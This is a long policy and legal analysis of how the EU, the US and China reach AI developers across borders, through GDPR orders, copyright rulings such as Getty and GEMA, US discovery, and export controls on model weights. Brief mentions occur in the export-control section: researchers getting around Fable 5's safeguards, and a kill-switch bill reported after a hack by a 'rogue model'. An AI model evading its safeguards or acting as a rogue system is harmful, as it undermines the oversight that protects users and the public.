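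The same newsletter describes an open letter urging EU leaders to follow the requests with evaluations, fines and, if necessary, removal from the market, which suggests that the Commission had not yet taken these steps. The signatories also point out that the strictest duties depend largely on what providers declare about themselves, and they want the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations.

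### The GDPR's reach

Data protection authorities had been demanding information from foreign AI developers for years before the AI Office could. Under Article 3 of the GDPR, a company with an office or subsidiary in the EU must follow the regulation for any processing connected with its activities there, even if the servers are elsewhere. A company with no EU presence must follow it when it offers people in the EU goods or services, even free ones, or monitors their behaviour there. Regulators look for signs that the company intended to serve people in the EU, such as a local language or currency, and a website merely being accessible there isn't enough.

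A free chatbot that accepts registrations from Italy and answers in Italian would probably meet this test. A developer that scrapes European websites but offers nothing in Europe is a harder case, because a regulator would have to show that copying pages about people counts as monitoring their behaviour, or that it relates to a service the developer later offers in the EU.

Once the GDPR applies, it reaches training data more directly than the AI Act does. Article 58 lets authorities obtain from the company "access to all personal data" and all other information they need. A large web crawl contains many names, photographs and biographical details, so this power could cover a good part of a training collection. Authorities can also ban processing, order erasure and fine a company up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

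European regulators can struggle to make a distant company obey. Authorities in France, Italy, Greece and the Netherlands imposed large fines on Clearview AI, an American company that built a facial-recognition database from pictures on the web. Clearview had no office in the EU and maintained that the GDPR did not apply to it. The authorities could impose the fines without Clearview's cooperation, but the company had no European bank account from which they could collect the money.

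### When a model contains personal data

The GDPR applies to the weights themselves only if they contain personal data. In July 2024 Hamburg's data protection authority argued that a language model doesn't store personal data, because its weights record statistical relations between fragments of words. On that view, a developer might break the law while collecting training data, but the finished model could still be distributed freely.

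The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, took a less generous view in Opinion 28/2024, published that December. It concluded that a model trained on personal data isn't automatically anonymous. To count as anonymous, the model has to pass two tests, taking into account all the means that anyone is reasonably likely to use:

- The likelihood that someone could extract personal data about the people in the training set directly from the model must be insignificant.
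- The likelihood of obtaining such data through ordinary queries, deliberately or by accident, must also be insignificant.

The Board left national authorities to decide each case. The evidence on memorised books supports its caution, because a model that has memorised little on average may still have memorised a lot about a particular person. Somebody whose biography appears on thousands of websites is at more risk than somebody mentioned once. This variation also makes the Board's tests hard to apply, because an authority can't try every name and every prompt.

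The Board also said that if a developer has trained on personal data unlawfully, an authority may order it to erase the unlawfully processed part of the dataset. If that isn't possible, the authority may order it to erase the whole dataset or even the model, provided this is proportionate. Another company that uses the model should make an appropriate check of whether the developer trained it lawfully. If the model is anonymous, however, the earlier breach doesn't make its later use unlawful under the GDPR.

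This last point gives developers a good reason to reduce memorisation. It also means the authority's power over a set of weights depends on a technical question that the developer is best placed to answer.

### Italy's order against DeepSeek

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, tested the GDPR's reach in January 2025, days after DeepSeek's chatbot became popular around the world. It asked the two Chinese companies behind the service what personal data they collected, from which sources and on what legal basis, whether they stored it in China, and what data they had used to train the model. If they had scraped data from the web, they also had to explain how they informed the people concerned.

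DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The Garante called the reply completely insufficient. On 30 January it ordered DeepSeek to immediately stop processing Italian users' data, and opened an investigation. The app had disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores a day earlier.

The Garante, Italy's data protection authority, had a better legal argument than DeepSeek. People in Italy could download the app and register, and the GDPR can apply to a company that has no office in the EU and charges no fee. DeepSeek's departure from the Italian app stores also suggests that it had been offering the service in Italy. But the Garante's victory was incomplete, because it did not get a satisfactory answer to its questions about the training data.

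The effect of such an order depends heavily on what the company wants. When the Garante issued a similar order over ChatGPT in March 2023, OpenAI blocked Italian users, negotiated, and returned about a month later with a fuller privacy notice and a form that let people object to the use of their data in training. OpenAI wanted paying customers in Italy and the rest of the EU, and apparently had more to lose than DeepSeek.

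### Blocking an app when the weights are public

Blocking a chatbot app helps protect people's data by preventing them from sending it through the app. DeepSeek's own service sent users' conversations to servers in China. Because of these transfers, Berlin's data protection commissioner took a similar approach in June 2025 and reported DeepSeek's app to Apple and Google as unlawful content. Both companies have European operations and much more reason than DeepSeek to cooperate with European authorities.

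Blocking the app did almost nothing to stop people using the model. DeepSeek had published R1's weights, and anyone in Italy could still download them from Hugging Face. The full model takes up about 671 gigabytes at one byte per weight, far too much for an ordinary laptop but manageable for a company with a suitable server. DeepSeek also released much smaller versions. Microsoft and Amazon added R1 to their cloud services in the same week as the Italian order, so customers could use it without sending anything to DeepSeek.

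This is a good result for users, because an Italian company that runs R1 on its own server keeps their conversations away from China and is answerable to the Garante. The block does not help people whose personal data is in the training set, because every downloaded copy contains whatever the model memorised. An authority could order European companies to stop using the model, but it would first have to identify them.

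The AI Act has the same limitation. The Commission can request that a provider recall a model. If the model is closed, the provider can stop serving it to European customers. If the weights are open, the provider can take down the official download page but can't delete other people's copies.

### Staff, American pressure and leaving the market

The AI Office unit that evaluates models had only 36 staff just before its powers began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Christoph cites a recommendation by the policy organisation Pour Demain that the office have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030. A team of 36 can send letters to 30 companies and compare the answers, but evaluating several frontier models at once, with access to their weights, would be much harder, though the Commission can appoint outside experts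 to help.

The EU might take about two years to fine an AI developer, judging by its enforcement of the Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms. The European Commission opened proceedings against the social network X in December 2023 and fined it €120 million two years later. An AI model would probably be obsolete by the end of a case that long. Information requests and interim measures are faster, so they may matter more than fines.

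American pressure could also slow enforcement. Within weeks of the fine against X, the US government barred Thierry Breton, the former commissioner most closely associated with the Digital Services Act, from entering the country. An official considering a €600 million fine against an American AI company has to expect some retaliation. The pressure may have eased a little since, though the Trump administration still conducts US trade policy. Uuk summarises a Financial Times report that the EU renewed its push for global AI rules after Democrats, helped by voters' concerns about AI, won both chambers of Congress in November 2026.

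A developer that dislikes European rules can also leave the EU market, though for most large companies this would cost more than complying. If the provider with a €20 billion turnover earned 15% of it in the EU, it would lose €3 billion a year by leaving, five times the maximum fine. The threat to leave is more credible from a company that earns little in Europe or wants to withhold only one product.

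Meta has come close to excluding the EU market. Its licence for the Llama 4 models, and for earlier Llama models that process images, grants no rights to people who live in the EU or companies based there, although they may use other companies' products that contain the models. Under the Commission's guidelines on general-purpose models, if a developer has clearly excluded the EU market but another company builds the model into a product sold there, that company becomes the model's provider and must give the AI Office documentation about training data it has never seen.

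## How courts treat training done in another country

Authors receive nothing from fines imposed by the AI Office, so those who want compensation have to go to court. Location matters far more under copyright law than under the AI Act, because authors have separate rights in each country and each country's law generally covers only acts done there. A claimant who relies on English law must therefore show that the developer did something in the United Kingdom that only the copyright owner may do or permit.

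Choosing a friendlier court doesn't change which country's law applies. Milejska (2026), in *Copyright law in European Union law and artificial intelligence*, examines the two EU regulations that govern cross-border copyright cases. Under Brussels I bis, a claimant can sue a company in the EU country where it is based. Under Rome II, the court then applies the law of the country for which the claimant seeks protection. A German author could sue OpenAI's subsidiary in Dublin over copying in Texas, but the Irish judge would in principle have to apply American law, including fair use.

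Four kinds of act could bring a developer within a country's copyright law.

| Act | Where it usually happens | Main difficulty for the claimant |
|---|---|---|
| Copying works to build a dataset or train a model | The developer's servers | The developer may do all of it abroad |
| Storing the weights | Data centres, and users' own machines if the weights are open | The court must accept that the weights contain a copy |
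| Importing or offering the model | Wherever the customers are | The law may cover only imports that are themselves copies |
| Producing output | Wherever the user is | The output must reproduce the claimant's own work |

A foreign developer can easily avoid training in the claimant's country, but it can't sell there without producing output for people who live there. Producing output is therefore the easiest act to locate in that country, though many authors will never find a passage from their work in the output.

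### Getty Images v. Stability AI

The picture agency Getty Images sued Stability AI in London over Stable Diffusion, an image generator whose weights anyone can download. According to Chambers' *Getty Images v Stability AI*, the claim served in May 2023 covered direct copying, dealing in infringing copies, database rights and trade marks. Getty had dropped much of the claim by the end of the trial.

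Paul, Weiss' *Getty Images v Stability AI* reports evidence that Stability had trained Stable Diffusion on Getty's pictures, probably in the United States. Getty could not show that the training had happened in Britain, and it dropped the training claim for lack of a link to the UK, as SCL's *High Court issues eagerly-awaited judgment in Getty v Stability AI case* explains. Getty also dropped its claim about copied output after Stability blocked the prompts that produced that output.

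In *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd*, a ruling on the terms of the final order, the judge, Joanna Smith (2025), notes that Getty pursued its training claim up to closing submissions, "at vast expense", and then abandoned it. She dismissed the claim but had the order mention the abandonment, so that nobody in Britain or elsewhere could later suggest she had decided the point. The case therefore doesn't establish that training on Getty's pictures was lawful anywhere.

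The only copyright claim left was about the weights. UK law forbids people to import or deal in an "infringing copy" if they know or have reason to believe it is one. An imported article can count as infringing if making it in the UK would have infringed copyright. Getty argued that Stable Diffusion met this test because training it in the UK would have been unlawful, even if Stability trained it elsewhere.

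The judge accepted several steps of this argument. According to the law firm Wiggin (2025), she held that an "article" need not be a physical object. According to Paul, Weiss, she also found that people in the UK who downloaded the weights had imported them, and that Stability would have had the necessary knowledge. But she held that an infringing copy must at least be a copy. IRIS, a European legal newsletter, quotes her conclusion that "the model weights are not themselves an infringing copy". She regarded the weights as the product of patterns the model had learned during training.

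She has allowed Getty to appeal on this point, which she described as novel and important, and the appeal is pending. If Getty wins, British copyright rules would effectively apply to foreign training whenever someone brought the resulting weights into the country. Even then, the rules might not apply to developers of closed models whose servers are abroad, because their British customers send prompts and receive answers without anyone importing the weights.

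In TechnoLlama's *Getty Images v Stability AI*, the copyright scholar Andrés Guadamuz finds it ironic that Britain's narrow exception for data mining can leave copyright owners with no British training to sue over. The narrow exception protects them unusually well on paper, but it also gives developers a reason to train elsewhere.

### GEMA v. OpenAI

On 11 November 2025, a week after the Getty judgment, a Munich court reached a different conclusion about weights. GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters, had sued two OpenAI companies over lyrics by nine well-known authors. Nobody disputed that OpenAI had trained on the lyrics (Klos, 2025, *Open AI must pay GEMA licence fee for ChatGPT*), but the parties disagreed about whether the models had memorised them.

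GEMA presented evidence that ChatGPT reproduced large parts of the lyrics word for word in reply to simple requests. According to the case summary *GEMA v. OpenAI*, the court found that GPT-4 and GPT-4o contained the lyrics in a reproducible form, and held that this memorisation was itself a reproduction. It also held that showing the lyrics to a user was a separate reproduction.

The Munich Regional Court held that OpenAI could not rely on the EU's exception for text and data mining, which permits copying for automated analysis unless the owner has opted out. Meese (2025), in *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI*, reports that the court applied the exception to assembling training data but not to training the model itself.

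The court ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing the lyrics and storing them on infrastructure in Germany. It also upheld GEMA's claims for damages and information, according to Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025). The storage order applies regardless of where OpenAI trained the model. OpenAI could try to avoid it by moving the weights to another country, but ChatGPT could still reproduce the lyrics for users in Germany.

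In *Lost in (incidental) memorization*, Jakub Wyczik argues that the court stretched the meaning of "reproduction" too far by treating the mere possibility of reconstructing a work as enough, even without a physical copy inside the model. The objection is weaker where a simple request produces the lyrics. A compressed music file also contains no recognisable song until software decodes it, yet it is still accepted as a copy. The objection is stronger if a user must supply half of the text to get the other half, because the user then contributes much of the result.

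The judgment is not final, and OpenAI's appeal is before the Higher Regional Court in Munich. Grünecker's *AI and Copyright Law* (2025) notes that the lower court could have asked the EU's Court of Justice to interpret the relevant directives but saw no need. The law firm Härting found this surprising in *GEMA wins against OpenAI*.

### Whether the two rulings can be reconciled

| | Getty (London) | GEMA (Munich) |
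|---|---|---|
| Works | Photographs | Song lyrics |
| Use in training | Supported by evidence, probably in the US | Undisputed |
| Argument about the weights | Making them in the UK would have infringed copyright | They contain the lyrics |
| Legal question | Is the model an "infringing copy"? | Is memorisation a "reproduction"? |
| Answer | No | Yes |
| Status | Appeal pending | Appeal pending |

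The results are compatible because the claimants argued different things. Getty relied on how Stability had made the model and didn't contend that Stable Diffusion stored its pictures, as William Fry's *Getty Images v Stability AI* points out. GEMA argued from what was in the model, and used the chatbot's answers as evidence. An English judge could follow the Getty ruling and still find that a different model, which recited a whole song on request, contained a copy of that song.

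The reasoning is harder to reconcile. The English judge treated learned patterns as not being a copy, while the Munich judges held that they can be one if they allow the model to reproduce the work. A British claim over memorised lyrics would force a court to choose between these views, and the Munich view seems better suited to such a case. The tests on extracted books show that a model may retain almost nothing of most works and nearly all of a few, so a single answer to whether weights are copies is unlikely to be right.

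Neither ruling makes foreign training unlawful. Even under the Munich approach, if no part of an author's work can be recovered from the weights, the author cannot claim that the model contains a copy and would have to sue where the training took place.

### Like Company v. Google

The EU's Court of Justice now has its first case on generative AI. The publisher Like Company, which runs Hungarian news sites, sued Google Ireland. It says Google used its articles to train Gemini and reproduced them in the chatbot's answers between June 2023 and May 2024. A Budapest court sent the Court of Justice four questions, two about training and two about the chatbot's answers. The Grand Chamber, which hears the court's most important cases, held a hearing on 10 March 2026, according to Google's law firm, Hengeler Mueller.

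At that hearing Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, who advises the judges, compared an AI model to a book that someone copies without permission in one country and distributes in another. Guadamuz criticises the comparison in IE-Forum's *An end to the input output dichotomy in AI copyright*, arguing that training produces an entirely different thing, so there is no copied book to distribute. The analogy works only if the weights contain the work, and courts in London and Munich disagree on whether they do.

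In his formal advice of 3 November 2026, Szpunar says the judges should not answer the training questions. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Comunicado de prensa n.º 155/26* (2026), he gives two reasons: nothing shows that Google trained Gemini on Like Company's articles, and training isn't an "online use" of a press publication, the only thing the publishers' special right covers. He adds that the data-mining exception generally permits training on protected works, which conflicts with the Munich court's narrower reading. *EuGH-Gutachten* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that developers still need lawful access and may not take works from obviously illegal sources such as pirate libraries.

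*Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026) also considers whether EU law can protect authors against training outside the EU, but Szpunar warns that some of his views on these hypothetical questions are provisional. He is firmer about chatbot answers, and thinks the EU can regulate them without applying its law outside its territory. If Gemini fetches an article from a publisher's site and uses it to answer a user, Google may infringe the publisher's right, although retelling the facts is allowed. The outcome would depend on whether Google bypassed a barrier such as a paywall, and on whether the answer repeats so much of the article's recognisable wording that the user no longer needs to read the original.

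The judges have not yet ruled. They often follow opinions like Szpunar's but don't have to. The European Copyright Society, a group of scholars, had urged them to be cautious because the facts of the case are unclear. If the judges follow Szpunar's advice, publishers will have a clearer claim over live retrieval, but the status of foreign training will remain unsettled.

The news agency ANI sued OpenAI in the Delhi High Court in 2024, and OpenAI objected that its servers and training were outside India. The questions the court listed to decide include whether it has jurisdiction and whether storing ANI's articles for training, or using them in answers, infringes Indian copyright.

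### What American lawsuits have revealed

Claimants in the United States have obtained far more information about training data than any disclosure law provides. In an American civil case, each side can demand relevant documents from the other before trial, a process called discovery. Judges can penalise a party that refuses.

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023. Its case is now being heard with those of other newspapers and many authors before Judge Sidney Stein in New York. OpenAI did not send these claimants a copy of its training data. Under a September 2024 arrangement in one of the authors' cases, their representatives could inspect it in a secured room, on a secured computer with no internet connection. They couldn't bring phones or cameras and could take only limited notes.

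The newspapers searched OpenAI's training data for their articles on two virtual machines that OpenAI provided. In November 2024 they told the court that they had spent more than 150 hours searching when OpenAI's engineers erased the results on one machine. OpenAI recovered much of the material but not the folder structure and file names, so the newspapers couldn't use it to show where their articles had gone in the training data. They didn't accuse OpenAI of erasing the results deliberately, and OpenAI blamed a settings change that the newspapers had requested. Inspection on a developer's own systems lets outsiders search the data, but they depend on the developer's equipment and care.

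The claimants also wanted to know how often ChatGPT repeats their work. In November 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to produce 20 million chat logs with identifying details removed. OpenAI objected that almost none of them related to the case, but Stein upheld the order in January 2026.

OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 named two collections, Books1 and Books2, but described them only as books from the internet. The lawsuits revealed that they came from Library Genesis, a pirate library, and that OpenAI had deleted them in 2022. OpenAI first said it deleted them because it had stopped using them, then claimed that its reasons were confidential legal advice. Wang ordered it to hand over internal messages about the deletion, and OpenAI said it would appeal.

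In the case that Richard Kadrey and other writers brought against Meta, unsealed messages showed employees discussing the use of Library Genesis, and the writers' lawyers said Meta had downloaded more than 80 terabytes from pirate collections. Neither the EU's form nor California's AB 2013 would require a developer to publish such messages, which show what its staff knew as well as what they collected.

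Most of what claimants find in discovery stays secret. Protective orders generally restrict datasets and code to lawyers and approved experts, who may use them only in that case, so an author who isn't part of the case can't find out from the newspapers' experts whether they saw her book. The public learned about Books2 because the parties argued about it in court filings. Discovery is also expensive, and most claimants settle or lose before a judge publishes detailed findings about the data.

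### Getting American evidence for a foreign case

A claimant abroad can ask an American court for evidence without suing there. Under a federal statute, section 1782 of title 28 of the US Code, a district court may order a company to produce documents or a witness if three conditions are met:

- The company resides or is "found" in the court's district.
- The evidence is for use in a foreign or international tribunal, in a case that has begun or that the applicant is seriously preparing.
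- The applicant is the tribunal itself or someone with an interest in the case, such as a party.

The judge can still refuse. In *Intel v. AMD* (2004), AMD wanted Intel's documents for a complaint to the European Commission. The US Supreme Court held that the statute allowed this, but told judges to consider whether the company is already a party to the foreign case, whether the foreign tribunal would welcome the help, whether the applicant is trying to evade that country's limits on evidence, and whether the request is too burdensome. The district court in northern California then refused AMD's request. That court's district includes San Francisco, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters.

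Suppose an illustrator finds a near-copy of her drawing in a chatbot's output and sues the developer's Irish subsidiary in Germany. She could ask a Californian court to make the American parent search its crawl logs for her website. The request would be reasonable because it is narrow and the parent isn't a party to her case. A request for the whole training set would probably fail.

She would also have to explain why the evidence matters in Germany. If German law covers only copying in Germany, proof that the parent copied her drawing in Texas doesn't establish an infringement. That proof could still help her show that the resemblance wasn't a coincidence. In a case like Getty's, records showing where the training took place would be more valuable.

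The alternative is the Hague Evidence Convention of 1970. She would have to persuade the German court to send a formal letter of request to the US Justice Department, which would pass it to an American court. German civil procedure has nothing like American discovery, so the German judge would expect her to identify the documents fairly precisely. Section 1782 is usually quicker and gives her more control.

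The convention matters more for evidence in countries that have no equivalent of section 1782. China belongs to it, but has declared that it will execute requests for pre-trial discovery of documents only if they list the documents and show a direct, close connection with the case. An author who doesn't know what datasets DeepSeek holds would struggle to write such a list. Claimants abroad can therefore get records from American developers much more easily than from Chinese developers.

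### Presuming that the developer used the work

Some legislators want to spare authors this search by having courts presume that a developer used a work unless it proves otherwise. The European Parliament has recommended this for some cases in which a developer isn't fully transparent. Two national bills would apply it in other circumstances:

- A bill that French senators introduced in December 2025 would apply the presumption if some sign in the system's development, deployment or output made the use plausible.
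- The TRAIN Act, which US Senator Peter Welch first introduced in 2024, would let copyright owners obtain a subpoena for training records if they believed in good faith that a developer had used their work. A court would presume copying if the developer failed to comply.

The case for a presumption is that only the developer knows what data it used. Authors can't inspect that data, and a negative result from a test on the finished model proves little. Without a presumption, a developer that destroys its records may be safer than one that keeps them. Patent law already deals with a similar problem. Under the World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property, courts can make a defendant prove that it did not use a patented manufacturing process. The defendant's product must be identical to the one the patented process makes, and other conditions apply, such as that the patent owner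 made reasonable efforts to find out which process the defendant used but failed.

An innocent developer may be unable to prove its innocence. To show that it didn't train on a drawing, it needs a complete record of its training data, and a developer who used a public archive in 2021 may not have one. A presumption that is too easy to trigger would make this problem much worse. In the earlier example of a million documents, only 17% of the statistical flags were right, so a presumption based on a flag alone would be wrong for about five out of six flagged works. Small developers would then have to defend those cases or settle them.

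In *The Battle for Data*, a Meta-funded policy brief, Biga (2026) groups a rebuttable presumption with compulsory licensing of every work as a major barrier to data access. That seems too strong for a presumption like Welch's, which a developer could avoid by answering the subpoena. Biga argues more convincingly that copyright still protects authors against a model's output even if the law permits training, but an author can use that protection only if the model produces something recognisably hers.

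A good compromise would require some evidence of use and apply the presumption only when the developer had failed to keep or produce records the law already required. It would cover models trained after the law took effect, and let a developer respond with a search of its logs that an independent expert could check in confidence. This would give honest developers an inexpensive defence and others a reason to start keeping records.

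Even a strong presumption of use would probably not have changed the result in any of the three European cases. Getty had evidence that Stability used its pictures, but its claim failed because the training happened abroad. OpenAI didn't dispute that it had trained on GEMA's lyrics. Like Company lacks proof of use, but Szpunar would reject its training claim even if it had proof, because training isn't an online use of a press publication. To help claimants like Getty, a legislature would also have to presume that the training happened in the claimant's country, which would usually be false for most countries.

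## How governments restrict the movement of weights

Copyright courts consider where a developer trained its model, while export controls apply after training, when the developer wants to send the weights to another country or let foreigners use them. The United States and China have both written export rules for weights, but in early December 2026 neither had a general licensing requirement for them in force.

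### What counts as an export

American export controls are in the Export Administration Regulations, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers. A company needs a licence only if its item is on a control list or BIS has restricted that kind of transaction. Suppose closed weights were on the list and an American developer did four things:

- copied the weights to its own data centre in Frankfurt
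- sent the file to a customer in Brazil
- let an Indian engineer in its San Francisco office work directly with the weights
- let a customer in Kenya send prompts to the model over the internet

Copying the file to Frankfurt or Brazil is an export because the weights leave the United States, and the developer's ownership of the Frankfurt servers doesn't change that. Letting the engineer work with the weights is a "deemed export" to India, unless she is a permanent US resident. As Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country.

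BIS has traditionally not treated use like the Kenyan customer's as an export. The customer receives text but never sees the weights or source code. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites BIS opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which concluded that remote use of software isn't an export if the provider transfers no technology or source code. The distinction also has a practical basis, because a developer that keeps the weights can watch for misuse and cut a customer off, which it can't do once the customer has them.

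Customers can use a model's answers to distil some of its abilities into their own models, but Harvard Law Review questions whether this makes access to the model an export. It draws an analogy with ordinary software. The deemed-export rule covers source code, which people can read, but not object code, the version a computer runs, even though a patient engineer can partly reconstruct source code from object code.

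Congress could change this with the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS regulate remote access to controlled technology. The House passed the bill in January 2026, and it was still pending in June. Even without it, some of a model's answers might count as exports. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) points out that controlled "technology" includes information necessary to develop or use other controlled items, which could cover a model's instructions for building a cyberweapon.

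### The American rule of January 2025

BIS first put weights on the control list with the AI Diffusion Rule, issued in January 2025 in the last days of the Biden administration. The rule mainly concerned chips, but it also created a category, 4E091, for closed weights trained with more than 10^26 operations. BIS would normally refuse a licence to export them, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*. Akin Gump's *BIS Issues New Framework for AI Diffusion* notes that the rule did not control weights that anyone could download.

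AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025) contains a large exception for companies from the United States and listed close allies. These companies could keep controlled weights in most countries without a licence if the data centre met strict security standards, but not in Macau or in countries under an American arms embargo, such as China. The guidelines for approved data centres also allowed them to sell access to models through an API.

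BIS also claimed authority over the weights of closed models trained abroad on chips covered by American export rules, and over later fine-tuned versions. A Brazilian company that trained such a model in São Paulo would apparently have needed an American licence to send its own weights to Chile.

None of this took practical effect. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply, but on 13 May the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule and planned to rescind it. GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a decision by Congress's audit office, found that the rule remained legally in effect. The control on weights therefore stayed in the regulations, though officials had been told not to enforce it. Many accounts nevertheless describe the announcement as the rescission itself.

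BIS sent a final rule to the White House for review in February 2026 and withdrew it in March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). BIS removed category 4E091 on 19 November 2026 as part of a new rule on chips.

### What a computing threshold misses

Developers usually estimate the operations in a training run by multiplying the number of weights by the number of tokens and then by six. For the larger Olmo 3 model, with 32 billion weights and 5.9 trillion tokens of pretraining, that gives about 1.1 × 10^24, or roughly 1% of the American threshold of 10^26. A model with a trillion weights would reach that threshold after training on about 17 trillion tokens.

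The threshold would have missed many of the highly capable models it was meant to identify. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, had taken fewer than 10^26 operations to train.

Developers can now train models of a given ability with fewer operations. Because DeepSeek's R1 has a mixture-of-experts design, training it takes about an eighteenth of the operations that its total number of weights would suggest. Better data, better algorithms and distillation reduce the number further. As a result, a fixed threshold for training operations covers fewer of the best models each year.

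Kaplan also wrote that public estimates of Claude's training computation are typically too high. A regulator that relied on them could impose controls on models below the threshold, so it would need the developer's own figures.

A computing threshold still has advantages, because the developer can work out before training whether it will need a licence, and nobody has to agree on which tests measure dangerous ability. It seems better suited to deciding which models a government should examine than which ones a company may export. Lowering it far enough to cover every frontier model would also cover many ordinary ones.

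### The June 2026 order to Anthropic

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department imposed the first American export control on a particular AI model, using an "is informed" letter to Anthropic rather than a threshold. Such a letter imposes a licence requirement on one company immediately and without public consultation. Anthropic needed a licence before any foreign person, including its own foreign employees, could use its new Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. It couldn't reliably sort its users by nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

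The government acted after researchers at Amazon found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, according to AP's *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026). Rozenshtein quotes David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, as saying the method enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". Anthropic replied that the method had revealed only a few minor software flaws, which other public models could also find.

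The letter cited two legal grounds. One was a power to impose interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The other was a regulation on exports that might help military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown found no precedent for using these grounds against every foreign person. The power over emerging technology seems to fit better, but it still applies only if using a model counts as exporting it, and BIS's own opinions suggest it doesn't.

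On 26 June the department exempted some trusted partners from the Mythos 5 restriction. Four days later it withdrew the licence requirement for both models, in a letter quoted in Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). A customer with employees in Canada had already sued, arguing that the department had exceeded its powers. Because the order has been withdrawn, a court may never decide whether it did. S&P Global (2026) reports that BIS head Jeffrey Kessler told a House committee that other agencies had not formally reviewed the decision and that the law didn't require them to.

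The doubtful legal basis made little difference at the time, because Anthropic obeyed within hours and its customers lost access long before any judge could have ruled.

### American controls since June

The government has since relied partly on voluntary cooperation. An executive order in early June set up a system that lets federal officials examine advanced models for up to 30 days before release. AP reports that OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 Sol model to government-approved customers at the administration's request. The review system leaves out open-weight models, though Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, reported in August that officials were considering adding them. Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free* reports that the White House doesn't plan to publish the system's details.

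The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill introduced on 23 July, would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to be able to slow them, suspend them or shut them down. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a shutdown if a system could cause catastrophic harm, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026). The Washington Examiner's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled after hack by rogue model* reports that the penalty could reach $20 million per violation. The bill concerns whether a model runs rather than who receives it, so it is not an export control. If Congress doesn't pass the bill before its session ends in early January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

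The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule of 19 November, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), controls chips instead of weights. Exporters need a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre if they know the centre will provide a significant amount of computing power to companies based in China or other embargoed countries. Because the licence requirement applies to the chips, BIS can restrict remote access without having to argue that access is itself an export.

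Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold for a significant amount of computing power, which is equivalent to about 760 Nvidia H100 chips. At a typical 40% efficiency, that many chips would take around ten years to perform 10^26 operations. The rule therefore applies to Chinese customers who rent far too little computing power to train a frontier model from scratch, but enough to run or fine-tune one.

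### China's draft catalogue

China keeps a catalogue of technologies that companies may not export, or may export only with a licence. On 16 October 2026 two ministries proposed 40 additions, of which 23 concern AI. The proposal would ban the export of 14 and restrict the export of the other 26. It was still a draft when the comment period ended on 15 November.

China's export ban would cover the core technology of large models trained on key sensitive national data, according to *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) in the state-run newspaper Global Times. It would also cover AI agents that serve national defence or critical information systems. The ban on models trained on sensitive data makes sense because models can memorise text, so a foreigner with the weights might be able to extract some of the data. To apply this part of the ban, officials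 would need good provenance records showing what data a developer trained on.

EconoTimes' *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access* (2026) reports that other large models would need a licence if they reached 10^26 training operations, had at least 2 trillion weights, or ranked in the global top ten in certain assessments. The top-ten test could cover an efficient model that the American threshold would have missed. But the draft doesn't identify the rankings, and a model can move in or out of the top ten as competitors release new models, so a developer may not know whether it needs a licence.

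China's commerce ministry says its main concern is whether restricted technology moves abroad. Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026) sets out how this would work:

- A developer could sell foreigners access through an API, app or website without a licence.
- Installing a restricted model on a foreign customer's premises could require one.
- A Chinese company that runs the model in its own overseas cloud could get a licence automatically.
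- Technology already public through open-source releases or academic papers would be exempt.

It's unclear how Chinese restrictions would apply if a Chinese developer trained or ran a model on servers that a foreign company owns. EconoTimes cites a Reuters report that researchers at major Chinese laboratories have asked for guidance on this. The American rule of November also restricts this arrangement, so a Chinese developer renting chips in Malaysia could need Beijing's permission to move its weights there, and the data centre could need Washington's permission to serve it.

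Since 16 October, companies have had to register exports of the listed technologies in advance, including transfers of ownership and licences for use abroad. This requirement also covers exports already under way. It lasts until the revised catalogue takes effect, according to China Daily's *Draft revision aims to better streamline tech exports* (2026). The ministry will therefore have a record of who is sending what abroad before it starts to refuse licences.

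| | US rule, January 2025 | US letter, June 2026 | China's draft, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Closed models above 10^26 operations | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Models that meet a size, computing or ranking test, or used sensitive data |
| Sending weights abroad | Licence usually refused, with exceptions for allies | Licence needed | Licence needed, or banned |
| Online access | Allowed | Licence needed for foreigners | Allowed |
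| Weights already public | Exempt | Not affected | Exempt |
| Status | Never enforced, removed November 2026 | Withdrawn after 18 days | Draft, with registration already required |

### Protecting weights from theft

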